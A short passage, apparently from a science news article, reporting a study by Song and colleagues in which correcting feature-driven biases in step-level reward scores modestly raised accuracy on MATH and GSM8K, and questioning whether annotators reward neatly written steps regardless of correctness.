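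Using the adjusted scores to guide the search for solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores. However, the correction lowered the scores of the highly scored wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average.

Song and colleagues blame features such as style, step length and common expressions, which they say annotators tend to reward whether or not the step is correct. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the selected features could also reflect the kinds of problem on which the model makes mistakes. But if annotators do mark neatly written steps as correct too often, a model trained on more of their step labels would learn the same shortcut.
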